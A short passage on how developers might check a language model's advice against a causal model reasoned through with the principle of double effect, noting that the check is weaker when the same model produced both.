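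Developers could also compare the two methods. If a language model recommended leaving a burning house but the principle of double effect, applied to a drafted causal model, forbade turning on the lights, the developers should check the draft. The comparison would be less useful if the same language model had produced both the recommendation and the causal model, since it might have omitted the smoke both times.
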